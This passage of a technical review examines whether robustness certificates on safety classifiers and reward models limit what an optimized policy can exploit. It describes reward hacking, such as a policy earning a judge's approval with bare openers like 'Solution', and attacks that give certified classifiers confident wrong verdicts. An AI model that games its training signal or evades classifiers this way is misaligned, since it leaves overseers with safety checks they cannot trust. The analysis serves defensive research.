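The last row of the table is closer to an ordinary error rate because its images were not selected for fooling the two certified classifiers. Song and colleagues made the images to fool a third classifier, which was trained for robustness but not certified, and kept those that people confirmed. On these images, the error rate rose from 4.2% to 22.9% for the first certified classifier and from 1.8% to 15.7% for the second. In a variant that also added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the second certified classifier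 was wrong on 37.0% of the images. A developer who uses a separate classifier to catch a policy's exploits can expect some of them to fool both classifiers.

Workers shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time for the first classifier and 78.2% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Being able to spot the generated image matters little for a safety classifier, because a picture of a stabbing is violent even if it doesn't look like a photograph. A more serious limitation is that handwritten digits are small and simple, and people rarely disagree about them. For violence, the developer would also need to record how often labellers disagree, because a policy could move toward disputed pictures.

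### Altered photographs and randomized smoothing

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) later tested randomized smoothing on larger, more realistic images in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*. They used StyleGAN, an image generator with separate controls for broad style and fine detail. Changing the style controls can recolour a scene or rotate or remove an object, while changing the detail controls has barely visible effects. They ran a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 on 400 style-altered and 400 detail-altered images, all of cars or cats.

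The classifier was right on 63.1% of unaltered images, 37.8% of those with altered detail and 21.7% of those with altered style. In a larger set of 4,800 altered images, the majority of three human workers chose the intended label 99.2% of the time.

These figures are accuracy rates on a given set of images, unlike Song and colleagues' 86.6%. Poursaeed and colleagues seem to have made the images to fool an ordinary network and then tested the smoothed classifier on them, so an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might have lowered its accuracy further. But they don't report accuracy on unaltered generated images, and if the 63.1% is for real photographs, part of the drop may come from the images being synthetic.

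The 2019 version of the work claims that the attack can "break" the certified defence, which is too strong. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, no certified radius can exceed about 1.9. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by little more than one brightness step out of 255. Turning or recolouring a car changes the image far more than that, so the certificates did not cover the altered pictures.

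### A judge that accepted nearly empty replies

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure similar to those in the image tests, but found by accident rather than by deliberate search, while training a language model to answer questions. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each reply against a reference answer and rewarded a match. During one run, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped answering the questions and was giving only openers such as "Solution", which the judge consistently marked correct.

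Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such phrases and symbols on five sets of questions. The judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and 90.9% of the time for the worst combination of phrase and question set. The same judge was right on 94.3% of the ordinary answers in VerifyBench, a public test for such judges. Its accuracy on ordinary answers therefore did not predict how it would judge the replies that training produced.

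This judge had no robustness certificate, so the collapse does not show a certificate failing. But suppose the developer had certified the judge's verdict on thousands of worked solutions, each against any six word edits. A 200-token solution is more than 170 edits away from a reply of fewer than 30 tokens, so none of the certificates would have applied to the collapsed replies, though all of them could have been valid throughout the run.

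Anchors placed at short, worthless replies would be closer to the optimized outputs, but the true label of a very short text changes too quickly for an edit-based certificate to be useful. Any one-token reply can be turned into any other by a single replacement. If the right answer to a question is "4", the worthless reply "Solution" is one edit away, so a judge that labels both correctly cannot have a certificate for even one edit at either reply.

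Zhao and colleagues used learned features, in this case text embeddings, to look for more phrases like those already known to fool judges. One phrase with a similar embedding, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The similarity was a reason to test the phrase, but only the test showed that it worked.

### Following a policy through training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this kind of collapse under controlled conditions. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They repeated this with seven judges, none of them certified. Every ten training steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice, and a checker that the policy never saw compared the answers with the correct ones. They recorded how many wrong replies the judge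 accepted that belonged to one of 14 known worthless types. They counted a type as exploited once its share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, always on hard problems. The policy rarely earned rewards legitimately on those problems, so the training algorithm gave more weight to each reward for a worthless reply. This frequency is artificial, however. The original model gave replies of the 14 types only 19 times in 174,760, too seldom for training to reinforce them, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of them. In three control runs without those examples, nothing was exploited.

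Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced each type of reply and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Their main result was that, in all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product of these two rates. The judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone predicted the right type in only six. For a safety classifier, this suggests grouping the uncovered outputs by kind and starting the labelling with the kinds that the policy often produces and the classifier often accepts. Distance from the anchors cannot supply that order, because it shows only where the certificates stop applying.

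The prediction holds only for the first exploited type. In several runs another type later replaced it, once after 130 more steps, and the judge accepted the later type more readily than the first. The developer therefore has to keep labelling after finding and understanding one failure.

A count based on known types will also miss new ones, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find some. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) needs no list of types because it tracks the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth during training, and treats a fall as reward hacking. The judge stays fixed, so a lasting fall must come from a change in what the policy produces.

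A developer can apply the same measure to a safety classifier, but people have to label the outputs because there is no answer key. Sampling 200 outputs every ten steps, as Lyu and colleagues did, would yield about 6,000 outputs over a 300-step run. With five labellers per output, as in Song and colleagues' test, the run would require about 30,000 judgements.

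## Certifying each new output as it appears

A developer who finds almost no outputs near an anchor can instead run the certifier on every output the policy produces and reject those that fail. This is possible because the certifier works on any input, labelled or not. In the running example, the system would accept a picture only if the classifier labels it "not violent" and the certified radius is at least 0.5. Every accepted picture would then have its own certificate, however far it is from the 10,000 labelled images.

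The check can take little compute. A Lipschitz certificate needs one run of the network. With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of about 84%, which 1,000 noisy copies can establish if about 88% of them agree. That takes roughly a sixth of a second per small image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported.

The error probability α matters more here than it does for a fixed set of anchors, because a policy makes many attempts. At α = 0.001, an output that should not be certified has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being certified on each attempt, so a search that keeps resubmitting it could eventually succeed. The developer should choose α based on the total number of attempts.

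### What the check removes

Many attacks look for the smallest change that reverses a verdict. The resulting image is almost on the boundary between verdicts, so its certified radius is close to zero. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that such an image would probably attract further inspection, so the attack they study looks for wrong verdicts with a radius above zero. A policy in training might also find fragile exploits, such as a violent picture that the classifier accepts only because of a precise pixel pattern. The check rejects that picture because a slightly different pattern would reverse the verdict.

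The check also widens the protected region around violent anchors. Suppose the classifier rejects everything within 0.5 of a violent anchor and accepts everything within 0.5 of a new output. If the two were less than 1.0 apart, the classifier would have to both reject and accept the point halfway between them, which is impossible. Outputs that pass the check are therefore at least 1.0 away from every such anchor, twice the distance that the anchor's own certificate guarantees. This gain is small in pixel space, where a new picture is usually much more than 1.0 away from every anchor.

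Certifying an output does not show that the classifier's verdict is correct, because a wrong verdict can also be certified. Mangal and colleagues' theorem on certification in use covers only altered copies of genuine images. In a later position paper, Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a certifier currently gives its operator is the absence of a certificate. This is slightly too strong, since a certificate does rule out small manipulations that change the verdict, but it fairly describes what a developer learns about whether a policy's output is safe.

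### A stricter threshold on the same score

For Lipschitz certificates and smoothing, requiring a minimum radius is the same as raising the threshold for acceptance. A Lipschitz certificate has radius |*s*(*x*)| / *K*, so with *K* = 1, a required radius of 0.5 means accepting only pictures that score above 0.5, whereas the classifier alone would accept any score above zero. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, the same requirement means accepting only pictures that get at least 84% of the vote, instead of a bare majority. Both methods use no evidence about the picture beyond its score or vote share. With bound propagation, the radius also depends on how the network behaves around each picture.

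A stricter threshold rejects more ordinary images. A system that required a radius of 0.42 from the CIFAR-10 network described earlier would reject about 40% of the photographs that the network classifies correctly.

In return, the developer can expect fewer false acceptances among ordinary images, where errors often have middling scores. Optimized outputs are harder to catch this way because training has already raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues reported gibberish that scored higher than good reference answers on a reward model, so raising the threshold on that score would have tended to remove the good answers first.

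### Altered photographs that kept a certificate

A smoothed classifier's wrong verdicts can also have large certified radii. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed this in *Breaking certified defenses* by altering photographs until the classifier mislabelled them and gave almost all their noisy copies the same wrong label. The alterations went well beyond the original photograph's certified radius in Euclidean distance, but they were smooth and similar across the three colours, so the picture still looked natural. Among photographs on which the classifier did not abstain, the less restricted version of the method always found an alteration that led to a wrong label.

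| Test set | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural photographs | Mean radius, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a developer who required a certified radius of at least 0.5 would have rejected the average natural photograph and accepted the average altered one.

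Ghiasi and colleagues claim that, across models and noise levels, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones. The ImageNet results do not support this. At σ = 0.25 the two means are almost equal, and at the higher noise levels the altered images had clearly smaller radii. However, the ImageNet search covered only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, because trying them all would have taken too much computing, while the CIFAR-10 search could cover all nine. Trying more labels could only increase the largest radius found for each image, so the ImageNet figures probably understate what a full search would find. They still suggest that a wide region of wrong verdicts is harder to find for some classifiers than for others.

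All the certificates in this experiment are correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues say. Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so a photograph with a radius of 0.47 and a mislabelled copy with a radius of 0.65 must be at least 1.12 apart. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each value by about five of the 255 brightness steps. Certificates of the usual size do not rule out a change this large, which may leave the picture looking much the same.

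The result does not depend on smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks built for bound propagation. With a certificate covering changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, the smaller networks gave certified wrong classifications on an average of 46% of altered images, and the larger ones on 50%. On natural images, they gave certified correct classifications on only 42% and 46%, respectively. These shares follow from the paper's table of errors, but its text gives a conflicting figure of roughly 15% for the altered images.

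Adversarial training narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier trained on adversarial examples gave a mean radius of 0.60 for natural photographs and 0.65 for altered ones. A weakness of all these experiments is that Ghiasi and colleagues do not report asking people to label the altered images. The evidence that the true labels stayed the same is the limits they placed on the changes and the examples they print.

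### Smaller changes and stronger classifiers

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether wrong verdicts with large radii require such large changes in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. They concentrated their changes on the parts of a photograph that most influence the classifier, and limited the total Euclidean change to between 2 and 10. The change was about 13 in the two examples they print of the earlier attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. A total change of 4 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by 2.6 brightness steps, although concentrated changes are larger where they occur.

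The experiments covered three certified defences on ImageNet: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies the image. Each combination of defence and noise level used 100 images that the defence had classified correctly and certified.

The attack on the ensemble at σ = 0.25 succeeded on nearly 100% of photographs when any wrong label would do, compared with about 40% for the earlier attack. The higher figure may overstate the number of certified wrong labels, because the extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* (2025) counts every image that the classifier no longer certifies with its original label. That would include images on which the classifier abstains.

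In a stricter test, the attack had to make the classifier certify a wrong label chosen in advance. Against the same ensemble, it succeeded on more than 80% of photographs, while the earlier attack succeeded on just over 20%. More noise made the attack harder. In a smaller test at σ = 0.5, the ensemble certified the chosen wrong label on none of 20 photographs when the change was limited to 2, and on 30% of them when the limit was 10. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, with any wrong label allowed, the attack succeeded 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the change. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

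At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius of the mislabelled images approached or exceeded that of the original photographs, for both the single network and the ensemble. At σ = 1, the ensemble's radii for mislabelled images fell below those of the originals. In two printed examples, the original photographs had radii of 0.40 and 0.58, while mislabelled versions at distances of 4 and 6 both had a radius of 1.23. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If the examples come from that noise level, all 1,000 noisy copies of each mislabelled image received the wrong label.

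The abstention rates show that the check partly worked. In attacks targeting a chosen label against the single network at σ = 0.5, the classifier abstained on 84% of images when the total change was 2. The rate fell to 38% at a change of 8, then rose slightly to 45% at 10. Small changes often left an image close to a boundary, where the classifier abstained, while larger changes moved more images far enough past the boundary for it to return a label.

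Vo and colleagues stress that their attack does not invalidate any certificate. Each certificate still correctly rules out a manipulation within its stated distance, and the attack's manipulations were larger than that. They advise caution in treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. They also describe the changes as imperceptible, which their evidence does not establish. Paid workers chose the new attack's images as more natural than the earlier attack's 74% of the time at the smallest change and 62% at the largest. Because the workers compared two kinds of altered image, this does not show that people would miss the alteration or give the image its original label.

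### What a reward for certified acceptance would favour

Neither study trained a policy. Both used searches with full access to the classifier's internals, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually receives only scores, so its search is less precise. But the policy has more freedom, because it generates images from scratch and does not have to preserve a particular photograph. The two studies show that several kinds of certified classifier have wide regions where their verdicts are wrong, and that some of these regions are not far from ordinary photographs.

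Suppose the developer of the image generator rewards only certified acceptance. A violent picture that the classifier barely accepts gets no reward, so training will not reinforce it. But one in the middle of a wide accepted region gets as much reward as a harmless picture. If the developer uses the certified radius as the reward, training favours the interior of the widest accepted regions it can find, whether or not the classifier's verdicts there are correct.

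Whether the generator ends up in a region of wrong verdicts depends on the rest of its task. A generator rewarded only for certified acceptance could settle on plain grey squares, which are useless but not violent. Most generators must also match a prompt. If users ask for fight scenes and training rewards a close match, the highest-reward picture may be a violent one with a wide certificate. The certified reward steers the generator away from fragile errors, which leaves stable errors as the remaining way to both match the prompt and earn certified acceptance.

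A policy can also exploit a stable error more reliably. During training, the policy samples its outputs with some randomness, so an exploit that depends on exact pixel values will often fail on the next attempt. If an accepted violent picture has a certificate of radius 0.5, every picture within that distance is accepted too, and nearly all of them are still violent. The policy can repeat the exploit with small variations and be rewarded each time.

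The check may still be useful, because wide regions of wrong verdicts may be much rarer than narrow ones, and a policy might take longer to find them or not find them at all during training. The developer can test this by having people label a sample of the certified outputs at each checkpoint. For a fair comparison, the developer can train a second policy against the ordinary network, with the network's threshold raised until it rejects the same share of harmless photographs as the certified check. Without that comparison, the developer can't rule out that a fall in false acceptances came only from the check being stricter.

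### Certifying the training signal

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's parameters. Its method, SignCert-PO, holds the output fixed and measures how much the reward model's final layer must change before that output switches from encouraged to discouraged.

The method builds on a common way of training language models, in which the policy answers the same prompt several times (eight in most of the experiments) and the reward model scores each reply. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the reward model wrongly gives a worthless reply a positive advantage, training makes that reply more probable.

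The final layer of such a reward model usually computes a weighted sum. The earlier layers turn reply *j* into a list of features *h*ⱼ, and the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Let *w* be the list of weights, *h̄* the average features of the group, and *A*ⱼ the advantage. If the weights change by an amount δ, the advantage changes by δ · (*h*ⱼ − *h̄*), which is at most the length of δ times the length of *h*ⱼ − *h̄*. The sign of the advantage is therefore safe against any change in the weights smaller than

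Δⱼ = |*A*ⱼ| / ‖*h*ⱼ − *h̄*‖.

This has the same form as the Lipschitz radius, with a margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink.

Suppose a reward model has two features with weights (2, 1). One reply differs from the group's average features by (1, 0), which has length 1, so its advantage is 2 and its radius is 2 / 1 = 2. Another differs by (3, −4), which has length 5. Its advantage is also 2 · 3 − 1 · 4 = 2, but its radius is 2 / 5 = 0.4. Ordinary training would encourage both replies equally. Changing the weights from (2, 1) to (1.76, 1.32), a distance of 0.4, would reduce the second reply's advantage to zero.

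SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of the weight change the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.5, the first reply's factor is 0.75, so its advantage falls from 2 to 1.5. The second reply's factor is −0.25, so its advantage falls from 2 to −0.5 and training discourages it. In practice, the method sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the replies have a radius Δⱼ below ε.

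Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarizing online posts and following general instructions, using two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In place of human judges, a larger model labelled the reward model's training data and later judged how often the policy's replies beat reference answers. Each row of the table gives this win rate for the method and for the best of three rival methods.

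| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
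| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six rows, though its lead was small for the 3B models. On the instruction task, it improved both policies, while standard training made both worse. SignCert-PO added almost no computing time, but it still needed a KL penalty, since quality collapsed under both methods when that penalty was very small.

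The figures probably overstate what a developer would get, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate under the stand-in judge, and a developer without a trusted judge could not do that. The choice matters because the win rate for Pythia 1B ranged from 20.3%, no better than standard training, to 60.0%, depending on the fraction of replies with a radius below ε.

Much of the gain also seems to come from the size of the advantage, a simpler quantity than the radius. When Ono and colleagues weighted replies by that size alone, Pythia 1B reached 54.3%. The replies that SignCert-PO weighted least were mostly ones the reward model barely distinguished from the average.

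The certificate covers only changes to the final layer. To a first approximation, a change to the whole reward model can reverse the sign at a smaller distance. The radius was still a useful guide to how often the sign survived random changes to all the parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

A larger limitation is that a reward model can be stably wrong. The advantage equals *w* · (*h*ⱼ − *h̄*), so the radius simplifies to the length of *w* times the absolute cosine of the angle between *w* and *h*ⱼ − *h̄*. The radius is largest for replies that differ from the average in exactly the direction the reward model favours. If the training data led the model to weight length heavily, a padded and worthless reply could have nearly the largest radius possible, and SignCert-PO would reinforce it. Ono and colleagues cite a similar finding that policies still exploit ensembles of reward models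 when all the members have learned the same misleading feature.

The paper's illustration depends on the reward model's error being weak. The model has weights of 1.0 on three sound features and 0.4 on three misleading ones, and the method correctly gives small radii to the outputs that exploit the misleading features. If the misleading features had carried the heavier weights, those outputs would probably have had the largest radii in the group.

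## Deciding whether a guarantee near the anchors limits the optimum

Trained networks had wide regions of misclassified inputs, but a better network might not. Whether certificates at the anchors could ever rule out such regions is a question of logic, so hypothetical classifiers are enough to answer it.

### Perfect certificates and no limit on the policy

We assume that the 10,000 labelled images in the running example meet the conditions of Mangal and colleagues' theorem on certification after training. The true label is constant within 0.5 of each image, and images with different labels are more than 1.0 apart. We then define a classifier that returns an anchor's true label for any picture within 0.5 of that anchor and accepts every other picture.

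This classifier is right at every anchor and its output is constant within 0.5 of each one, so moving an anchor by up to 0.5 can never cause an error, and its verified robust accuracy on these images is 100%. But a new picture is usually far from every anchor (5.5 away in the earlier example), and the classifier accepts any such picture regardless of its content. Training a generator against this classifier therefore does not discourage violent images.

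The classifier in this construction has only memorized the anchors and would fail on fresh photographs. But the construction also works if the anchors are replaced with every photograph that the source of the test images could supply, assuming the same conditions hold for all of them. The verified robust accuracy is then 100% on any fresh sample from that source too, and the generator can still produce pictures that the source would never supply.

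If the classifier instead rejects everything outside the balls, it has the same certificates and the same verified robust accuracy, but it accepts no violent pictures. A developer who knows only the certificates can't tell the two classifiers apart. So an argument that the policy is safe needs another premise, either about how the classifier labels pictures away from the anchors or about which pictures the policy can produce.

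### A Lipschitz bound over the whole input space

The accepting classifier changes its verdict abruptly at the edge of a ball around a violent anchor. A small Lipschitz constant would rule that out, so it is a natural candidate for the missing premise. It isn't enough, as the following score shows:

*s*(*x*) = the minimum over all anchors *a*ᵢ of ( *s*ᵢ + *L* · ‖*x* − *a*ᵢ‖ ).

The function adds *L* times the picture's distance from each anchor to that anchor's score *s*ᵢ, and returns the smallest total. At an anchor, it returns that anchor's own score, as long as no two anchors' scores differ by more than *L* times the distance between them. Moving the picture by a distance *h* changes each total by at most *L* · *h*, so the smallest total also changes by at most *L* · *h*. The function therefore matches every anchor's score and has a Lipschitz constant of *L* over the whole input space.

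If *L* = 1, every violent anchor scores −0.5, every harmless one scores 0.5, and the classifier accepts scores above zero, then each anchor has a certified radius of 0.5. A violent picture 5.5 away from its nearest anchor scores at least −0.5 + 5.5 = 5.0, ten times the score of a harmless anchor. The classifier accepts every picture more than 0.5 from all the violent anchors, as the abrupt classifier did.

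The highest scores occur even farther from the anchors. If each of a picture's 3,072 values is 0 or 1 at random, its typical distance from any given image is at least 27.7. A standard probability bound shows that, wherever the 10,000 anchors are, at least one such picture is more than 25 away from all of them, and it scores above 24.5. That picture is harmless coloured static. But if users ask for fight scenes and training also rewards a match with the prompt, training can push the generator towards fight scenes that are far from the anchors, which this score favours.

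No other function with the same Lipschitz constant and anchor scores is higher anywhere. The lowest such function takes each anchor's score, subtracts *L* times the distance to that anchor, and keeps the largest result, so it falls with distance from the anchors and rejects everything far away. A real classifier lies somewhere between the two, and its Lipschitz constant and anchor scores don't determine where.

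### Networks that grow confident far from their data

ReLU networks, a common type, become more confident with distance from their training data, even though nobody trains them to be the worst function their constant allows. They are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence in one of its classes as close to 100% as desired.

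The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there, and from then on the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would almost never violate this assumption.

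A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap grows but does not stop it from growing. The theorem does not determine which class scores higher, and a safety classifier that confidently rejected everything far from the anchors would do no harm. But an optimizer can search for directions that lead to acceptance.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are limited to a fixed range. They therefore scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the values back into that range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

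Two training methods try to reduce this confidence. The first shows the network noise images and penalizes any preference among the ten classes. The second, which is stronger, searches near each noise image for the image that raises confidence most, and penalizes confidence there. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, where 10% means no preference.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst images near noise |
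|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs from other categories) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, without similar categories | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

The network trained on noise had low confidence on noise, but a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 raised its confidence almost all the way back up. The stronger method withstood that search without losing ordinary accuracy. Neither method lowered confidence much on photographs from other categories, and an image generator's outputs are more likely to resemble photographs than noise.

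Some classifiers do not stay highly confident far from their training images. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, which compute each score from functions that peak at the training images and fade with distance. When an input is far from every training image, the network therefore spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. A safety classifier of this kind that required, say, 90% confidence for acceptance would reject all such inputs. This would limit the policy, but the classifier would also reject harmless pictures that are unlike the training images.

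### When a guarantee at an anchor carries over

The missing premise has to connect the classifier with the true label. Imagine that the people who set the specification could give every picture a true safety score *s*\*(*x*), positive for safe pictures and negative for unsafe ones. Let *L*\* be the Lipschitz constant of this true score and *L* that of the classifier's score. If the two scores differ by at most *e* at an anchor, then at distance *d* from the anchor

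|*s*(*x*) − *s*\*(*x*)| ≤ *e* + (*L* + *L*\*) · *d*.

Between the anchor and the picture, the classifier's score changes by at most *L* · *d* and the true score by at most *L*\* · *d*. In the worst case, the two scores move in opposite directions and the gap between them grows by (*L* + *L*\*) · *d*.

If *L* = *L*\* = 1, *e* = 0.2, and the classifier accepts scores above 1.2, then the true score of an accepted picture is above 1.2 − 0.2 − 2*d*, or 1 − 2*d*. Acceptance therefore guarantees a positive true score only if *d* is at most 0.5. At *d* = 5.5, the two scores could differ by as much as 11.2, so a barely accepted picture could have a true score of about −10.

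Even within 0.5 of an anchor, the guarantee comes from the anchor's label and *L*\*, not from the classifier's own constant. An accepted picture at distance 0.4 has a classifier score above 1.2, so the anchor's classifier score is above 0.8, the anchor's true score is above 0.6, and the picture's true score is above 0.2. A developer who knows the anchor's true score can skip the steps involving the classifier, because the picture's true score is at least *s*\*(*a*) − *L*\* · *d*. This bound is never weaker than the one derived through the classifier.

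The classifier's verdict on the new picture adds information only if the classifier's error changes more slowly than *L* + *L*\* allows. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses the error's own rate of change for robots that plan with a learned model of their motion. The model's error at a new point is at most its error at a training point plus the distance between them times the Lipschitz constant of the error. In the paper's one-dimensional example, this constant is 0.19, the largest training error is 0.12, and every point in the region is within 0.36 of a training point, so the model's error there is at most 0.12 + 0.19 × 0.36, or about 0.19.

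If the safety classifier's error had a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 instead of 2, the guarantee in the example would extend to a distance of 10 and cover a picture 5.5 away. Certified training lowers *L*, the classifier's own Lipschitz constant, but that does not necessarily lower the error's constant. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same score has *L* = 0, but its error changes exactly as fast as the true score. The error's constant falls only if the classifier follows the true score away from the anchors.

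Better agreement at an anchor also extends the guarantee slightly. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses a separate error for each training point, so the bound is tighter near points where the model is accurate. In the safety example, an anchor with *e* = 0 would extend the guarantee only from 0.5 to 0.6, because most of the bound comes from the distance term.

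### The constant that nobody can compute

A developer can compute an upper bound on *L* because the classifier is a known program. Programming errors such as those in GloRo can be fixed, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier that is formally verified to be free of them. No certifier can compute *L*\*, because the true score exists only as the judgement that people would reach on each picture.

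An example can only give a lower bound on *L*\*. Suppose that turning ten black pixels white is enough to put a knife in an outstretched hand. This changes the picture by √30, or about 5.5. If the true score is 1 without the knife and −1 with it, *L*\* is at least 2/5.5, or about 0.36. It would be higher if an even smaller change to some other picture reversed its true label, which might be possible.

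This example also shows that tighter bounds alone would not solve the problem. A generated picture may well be 5.5 away from its nearest anchor. The true label can change within that distance, so the label of a harmless anchor is no evidence that a picture that far away is harmless.

Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant of the error statistically. They sample many pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch of pairs, and fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima. Their estimate is the upper endpoint of that distribution plus a safety margin. It overestimates the true constant with a chosen probability, but this is guaranteed only in the limit as batch size grows.

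Knuth and colleagues' robots were a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state and an arm with seven joints, and they could sample the robots' true motion. For a 3,072-dimensional image, each sample would need a human judgement, and random pairs of pictures would almost never differ only by a knife. Knuth and colleagues also note that their estimate can be infinite if the same input produces different outputs, as it does when two labellers disagree about a picture.

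Defining the true score so that *L*\* has a known bound only moves the uncertainty to *e*. Suppose the true score of a safe picture is its distance from the nearest unsafe picture, and that of an unsafe picture is minus its distance from the nearest safe one. Then *L*\* is at most 1, but nobody knows the true score at an anchor, because finding it means searching all the pictures around the anchor for one with the opposite label.

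A classifier trained on comparisons between outputs has a further problem with *e*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the rewards fit the data equally well if the same number is added to all of them. The developer must first decide which score means "barely safe", which requires people to label individual outputs as safe or unsafe.

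### Low average error and a bad optimum

Verified robust accuracy is an average over a distribution of test images. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study what a good average implies for an optimized policy. They measure a reward model's expected error on the data distribution and the regret of the policy that is best according to that reward model. Regret is how much less true reward this policy gets than the policy that is best under the true reward.

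"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret when the data distribution gives every possible action in every situation a positive probability. But how low the error must be depends on that distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen when a bad policy's actions are so rare in the data that the reward model can be completely wrong about them without exceeding the allowed error. Similar problems arise when training also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

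For a policy that produces a single output, both halves of the result follow from a short calculation. Let ε be the expected error and *m* the smallest probability that the data distribution gives to any output. The policy picks the output with the highest learned reward. If a different output is best, the learned reward must be too high for the chosen output, too low for the best one, or both, and these errors must total at least the regret. They add at least *m* times the regret to ε, so the regret is at most ε/*m*.

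This bound is useful if the policy can only choose among, say, 1,000 stock pictures that are equally common in the data. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, an expected error of 0.0001 limits the regret to 0.1. A generator that can produce any 32-by-32 colour image with 256 brightness levels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible outputs. At least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸ or less, so no error that a developer could measure would be small enough to make the bound useful.

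Conversely, suppose that some kind of violent picture makes up one in 100,000 test images. A reward model could give all of those pictures the highest possible reward, score every other image exactly right, and have an expected error of at most 0.00001. The policy that maximizes this reward could produce only those pictures.

### Why local robustness is still needed

Local robustness at violent anchors is still necessary for safety wherever the policy can reach. Suppose that the policy can reach every picture within 0.5 of a violent anchor, and that all of these pictures are violent. To prevent false acceptances there, the classifier must reject all of them, which makes it locally robust at that anchor by definition. At harmless anchors, local robustness prevents needless rejections, which matters for usefulness.

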